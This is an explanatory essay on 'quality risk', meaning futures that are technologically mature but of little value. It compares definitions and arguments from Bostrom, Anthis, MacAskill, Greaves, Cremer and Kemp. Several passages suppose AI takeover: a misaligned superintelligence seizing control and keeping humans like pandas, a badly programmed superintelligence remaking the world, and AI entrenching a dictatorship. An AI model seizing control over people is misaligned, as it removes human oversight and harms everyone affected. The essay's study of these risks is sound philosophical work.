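# Quality risks: futures that are technologically mature but not good, and how they differ from extinction risk

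## What a quality risk is

A quality risk is the risk that civilisation survives, becomes very large and technologically mature, and still is not very good. Such a civilisation could be rich and powerful and last for billions of years, yet contain little of value compared with what it could have contained, or so much suffering that it would have been better for it never to exist. Quality risk is usually contrasted with extinction risk, the risk that intelligent life originating on Earth ends prematurely.

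The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes one such future in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). People learn to upload minds, which means running a human brain's processing on a computer. Some uploads make many copies of themselves. Engineers then learn to split minds into modules (one for arithmetic, one for language, one for making decisions) and to connect modules from different minds. Modules that follow a common standard work together more easily and earn more, so competition favours them. Uploads begin to outsource their arithmetic, then their language, then even the decisions about their own lives. A few prefer to keep their minds whole, but they are less efficient and lose out over time. The result may be what Bostrom calls an uninhabited society, with enormous wealth and structures far more intelligent than anything alive today, but no conscious beings to benefit.

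He objects that these machines feel nothing, not that they have replaced biological humans, since he sees no fundamental moral difference between a mind that runs on neurons and one that runs on silicon. He isn't predicting this outcome, but wants to undermine the assumption that evolution, biological or technological, will keep leading somewhere good. He thinks there is no strong reason to believe either that it will or that it won't. In a companion scenario the workers stay conscious, but competition leaves them only drab, repetitive labour, without humour, love, games or art, so their lives hold very little of what makes life worth having.

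### The 2016 definition

The term "quality risk" comes from *Some considerations for different ways to reduce x-risk* (Jacy, 2016), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good. The post starts from Bostrom's earlier description of an existential risk ("x-risk") as one whose outcome would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Most discussion had dealt with annihilation. Jacy called risks of that kind "population risks" and the rest "quality risks".

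To define a quality risk, Jacy supposed that humanity's potential is to create a civilisation that is both very large and very good, where "very large" refers to the number of sentient beings and the reader decides what "very good" means. A quality risk is then "a risk of having a very large civilization that's not very good". An engineered pandemic that kills everyone is a population risk. A galaxy full of beings who suffer more than they enjoy is a quality failure, even though no population risk has occurred.

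Because the definition leaves "very good" open, a reader who thinks that only happiness matters and a reader who also cares about freedom or knowledge can both use the term, but they will apply it to different futures. Jacy asked them to grant only that some very large civilisations would not be very good. Futures that fall short range from one that is pleasant but much worse than what was possible to one that is worse than nothing. Jacy worried mainly about narrow moral concern. If the powerful beings of the future ignore the interests of the powerless, as people now mostly ignore the interests of farmed animals, civilisation could be both huge and bad.

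A reader asked in the comments whether quality risk meant only Bostrom's "flawed realisation" or also included "subsequent ruination". Jacy answered that it included both, and that "very large" meant roughly "technologically mature". "Flawed realisation", "subsequent ruination" and "technologically mature" all come from Bostrom's classification of existential risks, and the definition of quality risk is hard to apply without them.

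### Technological maturity and Bostrom's four classes

*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) defines technological maturity as having capabilities that bring economic productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum. A mature civilisation could presumably settle space with self-replicating probes, redesign human biology and build computers powerful enough to run whole minds. It counts as mature even if it has done none of this, as long as it could develop and deploy these technologies easily and quickly once it decided to.

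Bostrom then sorts existential risks by whether humanity reaches technological maturity and, if it does, in what condition. The last column of the table applies Jacy's answer to Bostrom's classes.

| Class | What happens | Subclasses | Quality risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity ends before it reaches technological maturity | None | No |
| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches maturity | Unrecovered collapse, plateauing, recurrent collapse | No |
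| Flawed realisation | Humanity reaches maturity in a dismally and irremediably flawed way | Unconsummated realisation, ephemeral realisation | Yes |
| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches maturity with good prospects, and later developments permanently ruin them | None | Yes |

Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life, and "intelligent" to mean capable of developing language, science, technology and cumulative culture. This definition doesn't require consciousness, so a civilisation of unconscious machines that inherited and extended our science would count as humanity surviving. The uninhabited society is therefore a flawed realisation rather than extinction, even though every human being may be gone and no one who matters morally has replaced them.

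Stagnation is the class that people most easily confuse with quality risk, because some of its scenarios are also bad places to live. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom 2002) describes one tyranny of each kind. In the first, a fundamentalist religious or ecological movement comes to dominate the world, prevents revolt with advanced surveillance or mind control, and stops technological progress. In the second, an intolerant world government controls a civilisation that already has advanced technology, and decides to realise only a very small part of the good things such a civilisation could contain. The victims might not notice much difference, but the first regime keeps humanity below technological maturity, so it is a case of permanent stagnation (plateauing, in Bostrom's 2013 terms). Its society never gets very large, is probably confined to one planet, and may not outlast the Earth's habitability,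 which the brightening Sun will end in perhaps a billion years. The second regime is a quality risk because its civilisation has nearly every capability that physics allows but uses it to achieve little of value.

"Very large" and "technologically mature" do not describe exactly the same futures. Bostrom mentions a small population that lives miserably in a wrecked ecosystem while great technological capabilities lie unused. This would be a flawed realisation if nobody could reverse it, but the civilisation would not be very large, so the wording of the original definition would exclude it, although Jacy's gloss in the comments would include it. This difference matters little, because most of the futures that worry people in this debate are both mature and enormous.

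A more important difference is that an observer has to judge what is valuable to identify the failures in the bottom half of the table. An observer can tell without a moral theory whether humanity has died out or stopped short of maturity, but not whether a mature civilisation is dismally flawed or its prospects are ruined. Two people could agree on every fact about a future and still disagree about whether it is a quality failure. Bostrom adds a case in which the judgement itself is the danger. Suppose a perfectly reliable genie offers humanity any future it wishes for, and everyone agrees on one. Humanity might still pick a future that looks the most desirable at the moment of choice but is in fact dismally flawed.

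### The two forms of flawed realisation

By definition, a flawed realisation is both dismally and irremediably flawed. "Dismally" means that the civilisation realises only a small part of the value it could have realised. Because the comparison is with what was possible, life in a dismally flawed future could still be better than life today. "Irremediably" means that nobody can feasibly fix the flaw afterwards, so a mature civilisation that starts out cruel or foolish and later reforms is not a flawed realisation. Bostrom sets no figure for how small a "small part" is, and Jacy sets none for "very good".

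Both judgements concern the whole future, not just the years right after maturity. A civilisation that has just matured holds one planet and perhaps some of the space nearby. Bostrom estimates that, because nothing travels faster than light, it would need billions of years to reach even 1% of the resources it could eventually command. Nearly all the value therefore depends on how well it uses resources later. By this standard, a delay of several million years before things go well is brief, and a very good first century counts for almost nothing if things get worse afterwards.

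In an unconsummated realisation, humanity develops mature technology but fails to put it to good use. Bostrom's leading example is a civilisation of unconscious machines, but the loss of value can also be partial. There might be some consciousness, though far less than a better use of the same resources would have produced. There might be a vast amount of poor-quality experience, in minds much less happy than they could have been. Or there might be vast numbers of very happy minds, with some other crucial ingredient of the best futures missing, which Bostrom does not specify. This last possibility is the hardest to guard against, because the inhabitants would be content and might see nothing to fix.

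In an ephemeral realisation the technology does good at first, but the way in which humanity reached maturity makes the good state unsustainable. Bostrom's main example is splintering. Humanity arrives at maturity divided into factions, and the divisions are such that it can never reunite. The transition may have been the last chance to form what he calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level. Without coordination, several processes could then wear away the value of the future:

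- Major powers might fight, or spend heavily on arms for wars that never come. Bostrom doubts that a war would go on for ever, since a treaty or a conquest would eventually end it.
- Large populations of machine intelligences might compete economically, with the results already described: no consciousness, or no fun.
- Factions might race to colonise space. The colonisers that spread fastest are those that spend everything they have on sending out more colonisers, so the race selects for them, and they burn up the resources that others might have lived on.

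In these cases, an early cause may do its damage only much later. Bostrom had already argued in 2002 that a colonisation race may be impossible to halt once it has begun, and that the only feasible remedy may be to prevent it from starting.

Ephemeral realisation also has early causes, which distinguishes it from subsequent ruination, in which something later wrecks a sound initial setup. Bostrom thinks the most likely cause of ruination is an encounter with hostile outsiders, such as extraterrestrials. He considers ruination unlikely, because a civilisation spread over many colonies and advised by superintelligent minds would be hard to ruin. He also holds that people alive today can do nothing about it except help humanity reach maturity in good order. So although quality risk formally spans two of his classes, almost all of the risk that people could act on now falls under flawed realisation.

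### How the terms developed

The idea of a quality risk predates the term. In 2002, Bostrom divided existential risks into bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers. Bangs are sudden extinctions. In a crunch, human life continues but never develops into "posthumanity", his term at the time for a technologically transformed successor civilisation. In a shriek, some form of posthumanity arrives but is "an extremely narrow band of what is possible and desirable", as when a badly programmed superintelligence or a single power-hungry upload takes over and remakes the world to suit its own goals. In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation arises and then gradually and irrevocably loses nearly everything of value.

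Four classes replaced these labels in 2013, but the old and new categories correspond only roughly. Shrieks became flawed realisations. The whimpers were split, with the colonisation race placed under ephemeral realisation and conquest by aliens under subsequent ruination.

In *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, the philosopher Nick Beckstead (2013) describes the world's development trajectory as a set of graphs over time, showing how rich people are, how happy they are, what technologies they have and how well things are going overall. A trajectory change is a lasting shift in those graphs. The United States Constitution caused one, because a different group of men could easily have written a different document, and the Constitution is hard to amend. Edison's invention of the light bulb did not cause a trajectory change, because someone else would have invented it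 if he had not.

Beckstead counted preventing an existential catastrophe as an extreme case of a trajectory change. A later forum post, *Past and future trajectory changes*, defines the term to exclude it. For comparing quality with survival, the most useful definition falls between these two and covers any lasting change in how good the long-run future is, other than by preventing extinction. It includes averting a flawed realisation but not stopping an asteroid.

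Jacy's 2016 post cited Beckstead's later work and did not claim the idea was new. It added a short name and the practical question of whether someone who cares about the far future should work on quality risks or extinction risks. The philosopher William MacAskill posed a similar choice in his book *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He explains in *Existential risk, and an alternative framework* that the value of humanity's future can be treated as its average value over time multiplied by its duration. In the book's terms, positive trajectory changes raise the average, and civilisational survival extends the duration.

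The current vocabulary comes from Better Futures, a series of essays from the research organisation Forethought that opens with *Introducing Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025). "Surviving" is the probability of avoiding a future of roughly zero value this century, and "Flourishing" is the expected value of the future if we do avoid one, as a share of the value of the best feasible future. Expected value is the average of the values of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. In one of MacAskill's examples, there is a 20% chance of not surviving, and survival would bring a future worth 10% of the best feasible one. Removing that risk adds 20% × 10%, or 2% of the value of the best future. MacAskill thinks that Flourishing deserves priority comparable to Surviving, and *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues that reducing existential risk should not be the sole priority.

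MacAskill's two terms do not exactly match the 2016 pair. Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* explains that "Not-Surviving" covers anything that soon locks us into a future of near-zero value, including extinction. Suppose that unconscious machines displaced all conscious life this century and kept control permanently. This is a quality failure on Jacy's definition, because the civilisation is vast and worthless, but a failure to survive in MacAskill's model. Futures full of astronomical suffering count against Flourishing in MacAskill's model and are also quality failures on Jacy's definition. An estimate of how much is at stake in "quality" therefore depends on which definition its author uses.

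## Where quality risk overlaps with existential risk, and where it does not

Bostrom's definition of existential risk covers nearly every quality risk that people could act on today. But some disappointing futures are too good to count as existential catastrophes on most definitions, though a reader with high standards might still call them quality failures. Philosophers define existential catastrophe in several ways, and the boundary depends on the definition.

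### Why extinction is not the test

The simplest definition of an existential catastrophe is human extinction. The philosopher Hilary Greaves argues in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023) that this definition includes some events it shouldn't and leaves out others that matter just as much.

Human extinction is not always an existential catastrophe. Humanity has to die out at some point, if only when the universe runs out of usable energy. Bostrom calls an end that late an existential success, as long as humanity has by then realised a reasonably large part of its potential. It would also not necessarily be bad if another species, or machines, with the same intelligence and capacity for wellbeing replaced *Homo sapiens*. Greaves therefore narrows the definition to the premature extinction of "Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life".

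With the word "sentient" in the definition, Bostrom's uninhabited society counts as an extinction rather than a flawed realisation, because no sentient beings are left. She adds that even this need not be a catastrophe if the machines went on to create many beings with good lives.

An existential catastrophe can happen without extinction. A nuclear war or a pandemic could leave a small population at subsistence level, with advanced civilisation never returning. Extreme climate change could permanently reduce the number of people the Earth can support without bringing extinction any closer. *Beyond Existential Risk* adds a case in which a superintelligent AI system whose goals conflict with ours takes control and produces a future of almost no value, but conserves human beings as we conserve giant pandas.

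Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, describe a totalitarian regime that uses mass surveillance to prevent any rebellion. It lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano fills the sky with ash, agriculture fails and everyone dies. Under a definition based on extinction, the catastrophe happens at the eruption. But most of the damage came when the regime took over, because after that something was bound to cause extinction eventually.

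### Loss of value, expected value and potential

Roughly, Greaves's broader definitions count any event about as bad as premature extinction, or worse, as an existential catastrophe. These definitions only work if premature extinction is extremely bad. Some people disagree that it is, because they give much more weight to suffering than to happiness, or because they think humans harm other animals so much that an early end would be good. Greaves assumes for simplicity that extinction would be very bad, and says that anyone who disagrees will need a different benchmark.

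One option is to define an existential catastrophe by its actual effects, as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. That value is whatever would be lost if everyone died painlessly today. But under this definition, trivial acts can qualify by accident. If you help a stranger across the road, you slightly change the timing of later events, including which children people conceive, and a century later this might lead to a permanent tyranny. The definition would then count your help as an existential catastrophe, which seems odd.

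Greaves doesn't think the oddity is a decisive objection, since nobody could have foreseen the result and the label gives no one a reason to stop helping strangers. She also considers counting only the harm contained in the event itself. That would exclude the road-crossing, but also takeovers and extinction, because most of what makes them so bad is spread over the whole future. The natural fix is to require that the harm be predictable, which brings the definition close to one based on expected value.

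In 2015, Cotton-Barratt and Ord defined an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. They imagine a totalitarian takeover from which humanity has only a slight chance of escaping. Bostrom's definition, which requires a permanent and drastic destruction of potential, doesn't clearly settle whether this takeover is an existential catastrophe. Leaving it out would exclude exactly the sort of event we want to prevent, but counting it would be strange if humanity later escaped, because the "permanent" loss would have been temporary. Cotton-Barratt and Ord conclude that potential is a matter of degree, and that the takeover reduces it without eliminating it.

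Suppose that humanity's prospects are worth 100 units before the takeover, that life under the regime is worth nothing, and that the chance of escape is 1%. The takeover cuts expected value from 100 to 1. If the chance of escape later disappears, expected value falls to 0, and humanity has suffered two existential catastrophes. If humanity does escape, expected value rises from 1 to 100. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call this kind of gain an existential eucatastrophe, after J. R. R. Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn at the end of a fairy tale.

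Greaves makes the definition precise. Let V be the value of the future, C the event in question, and X the immediate and painless extinction of humanity. C is an existential catastrophe if

E(V) − E(V if C) > α × [E(V) − E(V if X)]

where E is the expected value on the evidence available to whoever is judging, and α is the "large fraction". The bracket on the right is what extinction would cost, so the formula compares the cost of C with the cost of extinction.

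Greaves reads "if C" in "E(V if C)" causally, as how good the future would be if C were to happen. She does so because of a problem with reading the expression as the expected value after learning that C has happened. Suppose a dictatorship has secretly used AI to make itself permanent, while a resistance movement still hopes to overthrow it. When people discover the truth, they lose a reasonable hope, so on this evidential reading the discovery is itself an existential catastrophe. Intuitively, the catastrophe happened when the dictators took over, and the discovery only revealed it. On the causal reading, the discovery doesn't count as a catastrophe, because finding out that a regime is permanent doesn't make it permanent. Another solution would use objective chances in place of evidence, but Greaves finds it more complicated, because someone would have to say which level of description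 (physics, psychology, social science) supplies the chances.

Most writers on existential risk, including Bostrom, speak of lost potential instead. Greaves tries out three meanings of the word:

- Potential could be the value of the best future that is still possible. But a dictatorship with a 1% chance of escape leaves the best future possible, so it would destroy no potential. Strictly speaking, even extinction wouldn't, since a freak quantum fluctuation could in principle put humanity back together.
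- It could be how well things would go if humanity followed the best possible course of action. This excludes permanent tyrannies, which worry people precisely because humanity would not be following that course.
- It could be expected value, in which case a definition by potential is the same as the one above.

Greaves prefers the last, but adds that the loss of a large fraction of expected value must be permanent. Without that condition, the definition could cover a case where a sadist creates an astronomical number of people this century, tortures them all and dies, after which life returns to normal. The loss of expected value could be as large as in extinction, but the cases that actually worry people all make the whole future worse. She suggests a fraction of 90%, but says that 50% would also be reasonable.

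### Two disputes that are easy to confuse

Critics sometimes complain that people who work on existential risk neglect the quality of the future. They may mean that these people worry about extinction but overlook dismal futures, or that they worry about catastrophes but overlook futures that are merely much worse than they could have been.

Bostrom agrees with the critics about dismal futures. He wrote in 2013 that his three other classes were "of comparable seriousness" to extinction, and that most discussion so far had dealt only with extinction. This dispute is about where people put their attention, and settling it doesn't require a new concept. The same is true of Jacy Anthis's 2016 question of whether to work on quality risks or extinction risks, which divided existential risk into parts and asked which part deserved more work. One reader replied that much of the worry about AI was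 already about flawed realisations, in which the wrong values become permanent, more than about civilisation never getting big. *Jacy's Shortform*, a later set of notes by Anthis, suggests that the top priorities for both kinds of risk may largely coincide for now, since both call for basic research on controlling AI and on where the long-term future is heading.

Partial shortfalls are a more serious challenge, because they fall outside the concept. An existential catastrophe has to destroy potential drastically, and *Beyond Existential Risk* asks why only drastic losses should matter. The paper splits the benefit of any action into two parts. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if we do avoid it, with the subscript *x* for the action and *b* for a baseline in which we waste our resources. The benefit is then

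(P*x* − P*b*) × K*b* + P*x* × (K*x* − K*b*)

The first term is the action's existential impact, and the second is its trajectory impact. Suppose that terrorists with advanced bioweapons pose a 1% risk of extinction this century. A strong world government would remove the risk but also reduce diversity and entrench some authoritarian control, making the future 5% less valuable at every later time. If the future is otherwise worth 100 and there are no other risks, the government's existential impact is +1 and its trajectory impact is −5, so founding it lowers the future's expected value by 4. Someone following Bostrom's rule of thumb, Maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, would found it anyway.

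The numbers are invented, but the trade-off is plausible. A commenter on Jacy's post pointed out that surveillance and a single world power might well protect against extinction while making mediocre values more likely to become permanent. Bostrom warns that the global monitoring needed to control dangerous technologies could create new risks of stagnation or flawed realisation. However, he is warning about dismal outcomes, and a 5% loss is far from dismal. He has also said that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely futures divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones, and less useful if they are spread continuously between the two. The dispute over partial shortfalls therefore depends largely on how the value of possible futures is distributed.

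### Five futures compared

The table shows how three authors would classify five futures, assuming each is permanent and technologically mature. The tyranny realises very little of what was possible. In the common-sense utopia, about a hundred billion people are alive at any time. They are wonderfully happy and free to live as they like, war and environmental destruction have ended, and animals and artificial beings suffer very little.

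| Future | Bostrom | The 2016 post | MacAskill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconscious machine civilisation | Existential catastrophe | Quality failure | Failure of Surviving, if it takes over this century |
| Permanent tyranny | Existential catastrophe | Quality failure | Failure of Surviving if worth roughly nothing, otherwise of Flourishing |
| AI takeover that keeps humans alive | Existential catastrophe | Quality failure | Failure of Surviving |
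| Common-sense utopia | Existential catastrophe only if the best futures are vastly better | The reader decides | Survival, with low Flourishing |
| A future at 40% of its possible value | Probably not an existential catastrophe | The reader decides | Survival, with 60% of the value missing |

The machine civilisation fits the 2016 definition only as Jacy later explained it, because "very large" originally required sentient beings and this civilisation has none.

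The difference in vocabulary matters most for AI takeover. Bostrom and Jacy both treat takeover as a failure of quality whenever a large civilisation results. MacAskill puts it under Surviving, together with extinction, so his illustrative 20% chance of not surviving includes it. When he claims that Flourishing has greater scale than Surviving, he is comparing it with extinction and AI takeover combined. Someone who thinks of AI takeover as the main quality risk could misread him as saying that preventing takeover matters less than people suppose.

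The common-sense utopia shows how demanding Bostrom's definition can be. MacAskill thinks the gap between such a world and the best feasible futures might be much larger than the gap between our world and that utopia. If he is right and nobody could improve on the utopia later, it would realise only a small part of the possible value and would count as a flawed realisation. Anyone who finds that absurd has to deny either that the best futures are so much better or that missing them is a catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt and Ord point out more generally that Bostrom's benchmark is the best that humanity could hope for, so his definition counts it as a catastrophe if we merely miss out on a eucatastrophe.

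The future at 40% is hard to classify because Bostrom gives no figure for a "small part", though 40% would be a generous reading. On Greaves's definition, its classification depends on what we expected beforehand. If we expected 90% of the best feasible value and an event fixes the future at 40%, we lose 56% of that expected value. This is a catastrophe if a "large fraction" means 50%, but not if it means 90%. If we expected only 10%, which is roughly MacAskill's estimate, an event that guaranteed 40% would be excellent news and count as a eucatastrophe.

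### How flawed futures differ from extinction

A flawed future differs from extinction in ways that affect how people can study and prevent it, even when everyone agrees to call it an existential catastrophe. The most basic difference is that identifying a flawed future requires a value judgement. Bostrom counts every premature extinction as an existential catastrophe by stipulation, even one that some moral theory would regard as benign. Two forecasters with opposite moral views can therefore agree on the probability of extinction and disagree only about how much it matters, but they may disagree about the probability of flawed realisation because they judge different futures to be flawed.

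Researchers can avoid some of this by replacing the evaluative term with a concrete description, such as a worldwide dictatorship that AI makes permanent. Greaves recommends separate studies of this kind for scientific settings where people discourage value judgements. This makes the category narrower, and the choice of which futures to describe still reflects a view about which would be bad.

Extinction is also final for practical purposes. Bostrom allows that a new intelligent species might evolve while the Earth is still habitable, but he thinks this is far from certain, and its members might lack the qualities we have reason to value. A bad regime, by contrast, leaves people alive who may one day change it. Flawed realisations are irremediable by definition, but people living through one could not be sure that theirs was permanent. They would face a bad situation with an unknown chance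 of escape, and the size of that chance matters a great deal. If life under a regime is worth nothing and escape would restore everything, a 1% chance of escape makes the takeover almost as bad as extinction, while a 50% chance makes it half as bad.

People could mistake a flawed future for a success, which hardly anyone would do with extinction. MacAskill observes that people who try to picture utopia tend to describe a society like ours without its most glaring faults, and that the failures that worry him are much subtler than a near-term catastrophe. In Greaves's grimmer example of a secret dictatorship, people know that life is bad but don't know that it will stay bad.

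A flawed future can also be a greater loss than extinction, because it can be worse than nothing. Greaves's formula uses the loss from extinction as its unit, so extinction is always a 100% loss. An event that took the expected value of the future from 100 to −50 would be a 150% loss. Bostrom mentions a possible further category of "hellish" severity, for states much worse than death, but does not explore it.

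### The techno-utopian objection

In their chapter *Democratising Risk* (2024; preprint 2021), Cremer and Kemp object that the standard concept of existential risk builds in a particular vision of utopia. They trace this vision to three beliefs: that it is valuable for humans to develop beyond biological humanity, that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of wellbeing, and that effects on the distant future should often decide what we do now. Their main example is a future in which people live sustainably and equitably for a billion years without major technological progress. Bostrom's classification puts this future in the same category as near-term extinction in a nuclear war, which they expect most people to find unintuitive.

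Cremer and Kemp also argue that few people hold the underlying beliefs. In one survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of views that includes utilitarianism. They concede that unpopularity doesn't make a view wrong, but say that a field which claims to speak for all of humanity takes a risk when it relies on the values of a small group.

The example is a case of permanent stagnation, so it counts against Bostrom's wider category but not against the idea of quality risk, which concerns civilisations that do reach maturity. The underlying complaint still applies, because Bostrom also judges a mature civilisation by comparing the value it realises with the value its technology would have allowed. But Cremer and Kemp overstate how strict he is when they describe failure as anything short of full exploitation of the available matter. Bostrom calls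 a mature civilisation dismally flawed only if it realises no more than a small part of the possible value.

Bostrom's 2013 paper gives an answer of sorts, starting from our uncertainty about values. We may be badly confused about what is good, and may not yet be able to imagine the best futures, so it makes sense to preserve and improve our ability to recognise value and act on it. He wants humanity to reach a state with much better judgement, better global coordination and more advanced technology, which would give later and wiser people more options, without corrupting its values on the way. He thinks humanity should ideally acquire even the means to end its own existence, in the unlikely event that long and careful deliberation showed this to be best. On this account, extinction, tyranny and stagnation are all bad because they take away humanity's ability to choose, whatever the right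 choice would have been.

The argument from uncertainty explains why someone with no fixed utopia in mind could still want technological maturity. It fits less well with Bostrom's definition of stagnation, which would cover a society that could reach maturity with a few centuries of work but freely chooses, for a billion years, not to start. Such a society has kept its options open, so the argument gives no reason to call its choice a catastrophe.

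Cremer and Kemp doubt that keeping options open can be neutral. They criticize the philosopher Toby Ord's proposal that humanity should first make itself safe from existential risk and only then hold a "Long Reflection" on what its potential is. They argue that nobody wants to preserve the option of a dystopia, so people have to decide which futures are dystopian before the reflection begins. Someone who wants to overcome human biology would see slower technological progress as a danger, while someone who fears new weapons would see it as a safety measure. Cremer and Kemp grant that almost everyone would want to avoid some outcomes, such as a nuclear winter, but expect much less agreement about others.

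They propose studying the probability of extinction and global catastrophe separately from the ethics of extinction and of different forms of society. They suggest starting the ethical work with dystopias that most theories of value would reject, which is easier than agreeing on an ideal. Separating the two kinds of study would bring some clarity, since journalists have repeatedly reported Ord's one in six estimate for existential catastrophe as the chance of extinction. It would help less with quality risk, because researchers can't estimate the probability of a bad future until they decide which futures are bad.

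## The case for putting survival first

The philosopher Derek Parfit asked his readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the bigger difference is between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was very much bigger. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old, and the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, so the second war might prevent nearly all of human history from happening. Bostrom takes up this argument and quantifies it.

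### Bostrom's arithmetic

Suppose that the Earth can support a billion people at a time for another billion years. That makes 10¹⁸ years of human life, or 10¹⁶ lives of about a hundred years each. One millionth of one percentage point is a probability of 10⁻⁸. An action that lowers the risk of existential catastrophe by this tiny amount therefore saves, in expectation,

10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁸ lives

or a hundred million. This is the conservative figure, because it leaves out space settlement and minds that run on computers. For biological humans spread across the reachable universe, Bostrom's lower bound is 10³⁴ years of life. For minds on computers it is 10⁵⁴ years of experience, or 10⁵² lives. Even if this last figure has only a 1% chance of being right, he writes, cutting the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives,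 which is 10²⁰. His own inputs actually give 10³⁰, but his argument works equally well with either number.

The multiplication depends on moral assumptions that Bostrom states. He assumes that a life usually has significant positive value, that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that it doesn't matter when a life takes place or whether the person already exists. Someone who counts only people alive today would instead multiply 10⁻⁸ by about eight billion and get 80 lives. That is still worthwhile, but many ordinary charities could achieve a comparable benefit.

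The case for survival doesn't have to rest on multiplying a minute probability by an enormous payoff. Many people distrust such arguments, and Bostrom concedes in a note that theories which add up value have unresolved problems with extremely small chances. He reports that people who have studied existential risk typically put the total for this century at 10–20%, though he warns that these estimates rely heavily on subjective judgement. If the risk is anywhere near that high, a large project might plausibly lower it by a tenth of a percentage point, which would be worth 10¹³ lives on the conservative figure. A tenth of a percentage point is one in a thousand, and most people already take chances of disaster that size seriously.

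### What Maxipok covers

Bostrom concludes that anyone acting out of impersonal concern for humankind should follow Maxipok and maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning one that avoids existential catastrophe. In 2003 he had gone further, writing that minimising existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four" for utilitarians who want the greatest total wellbeing and are neutral about risk. By 2013 he called Maxipok at best "a rule of thumb or a prima facie suggestion", since there are clearly other moral ends. He meant it to help people set priorities, because altruism is scarce and people waste much of it on projects that achieve little.

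Maxipok differs from maximin, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst case. No action can rule out extinction entirely, because a collapse of the vacuum that began in a remote galaxy a billion years ago could reach us at any moment. Bostrom points out that maximin therefore implies we should start partying, on the assumption that we are doomed.

"Survival first" is a loose name for this view, because Maxipok also requires preventing flawed realisations. But it gives no reason to prefer one OK outcome to another, even if the first has 95% of the possible value and the second has 60%.

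*Beyond Existential Risk*, by William MacAskill and Guive Assadi, describes a stricter principle than Maxipok, called Max-PS, which says to maximise the probability that human-originating civilisation survives. This would be the right rule if everything short of extinction, including global dictatorships, eventually stopped mattering. Max-PS would not support work on AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, because a civilisation run by misaligned AI systems would still have originated with humans. Maxipok supports that work because such a civilisation might be worth almost nothing.

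### Dichotomy

Bostrom's arithmetic gives no reason to ignore partial shortfalls. If the future is worth 10¹⁶ lives, then making it better by a millionth of one per cent is also worth 10⁸ lives. Beckstead makes essentially this objection. He accepts that effects on the distant future far outweigh short-term effects, but says this leaves open whether preventing catastrophes is the best way to affect the distant future.

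Bostrom replied to Beckstead in 2013 that extinction is "quite dichotomous", and that many sufficiently good civilisations might over time approach the best possible track. If they do, people today can leave the details to their descendants. He granted in the same reply that a more careful analysis would go beyond the simple concept of existential risk, because values and global coordination might vary by degrees and make the long-run outcome correspondingly better or worse.

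MacAskill and Assadi make the idea precise in a claim they call Dichotomy. It says that the probability distribution over how much difference human-originating intelligent life makes to the value of the universe is "very strongly bimodal, no matter what actions we take". There is a significant probability that the difference is low or close to zero, a significant probability that it is very high, and little probability of anything between. According to Dichotomy, no action can move the future to a value outside these two clusters.

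Maxipok follows from Dichotomy given two further assumptions, which MacAskill and Assadi consider fairly innocuous. The first is that we can meaningfully change the total probability of the catastrophe cluster. The second is that moving the future within a cluster changes its value very little compared with moving it to the other cluster.

Suppose there is a 20% chance of catastrophe, that catastrophes are worth 0, and that all other futures are worth between 98 and 100. Improving the surviving futures from 98 to 100 adds 80% × 2, or 1.6. Cutting the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 15% adds 5% × 98, or 4.9. But if nobody could cut the risk by more than one percentage point, doing so would add at most 0.98, which is less than the 1.6 from improving quality. The argument therefore needs the first assumption.

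A more exact version of Bostrom's Maxipok is that, in the decisions that matter most for the long-term future, every action that is near-best overall is also close to near-best at reducing existential risk. "Near-best" might mean achieving 90% of the greatest possible benefit, and "close to near-best" 88%. If this is true, someone who looks only for large reductions in existential risk will not miss any of the best actions.

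MacAskill and Assadi consider three reasons to believe Dichotomy:

- **Convergence on the best:** any society that passes some threshold of decency will eventually reach a near-best form.
- **Bounded value:** there is a ceiling on how good the future can be, low enough that almost any surviving civilisation gets close to it.
- **Extremity of the best:** the best use of resources is so much better than almost any other likely use that a future without it is worth close to nothing in comparison.

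They reject the first two as support for Dichotomy. They are agnostic about the third, and doubt that it would establish Dichotomy even if it were true.

### Uncertainty and the averaging argument

Few people could be confident about claims like these, and MacAskill and Assadi argue that this uncertainty counts against Dichotomy. Suppose you are evenly split between two views. On the first, the future is equally likely to be worth 0 or 100. On the second, every value from 0 to 100 is equally likely. If you average the two, you get a 25% chance of 0, a 25% chance of 100, and a 50% chance spread evenly over the whole range. The chance of a future worth between 10 and 90 is now 40%, so your overall distribution isn't dichotomous, even though you give Dichotomy a 50% chance of being true. Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a short version of the paper, calls this uncertainty perhaps the deepest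 problem for Dichotomy.

MacAskill and Assadi acknowledge that the averaging is this simple only if the best futures are about equally good on both views. Suppose the best future is worth 10,000 on the first view and still 100 on the second. Every future on the second view is then worth at most 1% of the best future on the first. When the two views are averaged, futures again cluster either near zero or far above it, so someone who gave Dichotomy a 50% chance should act much as if it were true.

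The argument therefore depends on whether the best futures would be better if Dichotomy is true than if it is false. To find out, we would have to compare amounts of value across moral theories, and philosophers disagree about how to do this and even about whether such comparisons make sense.

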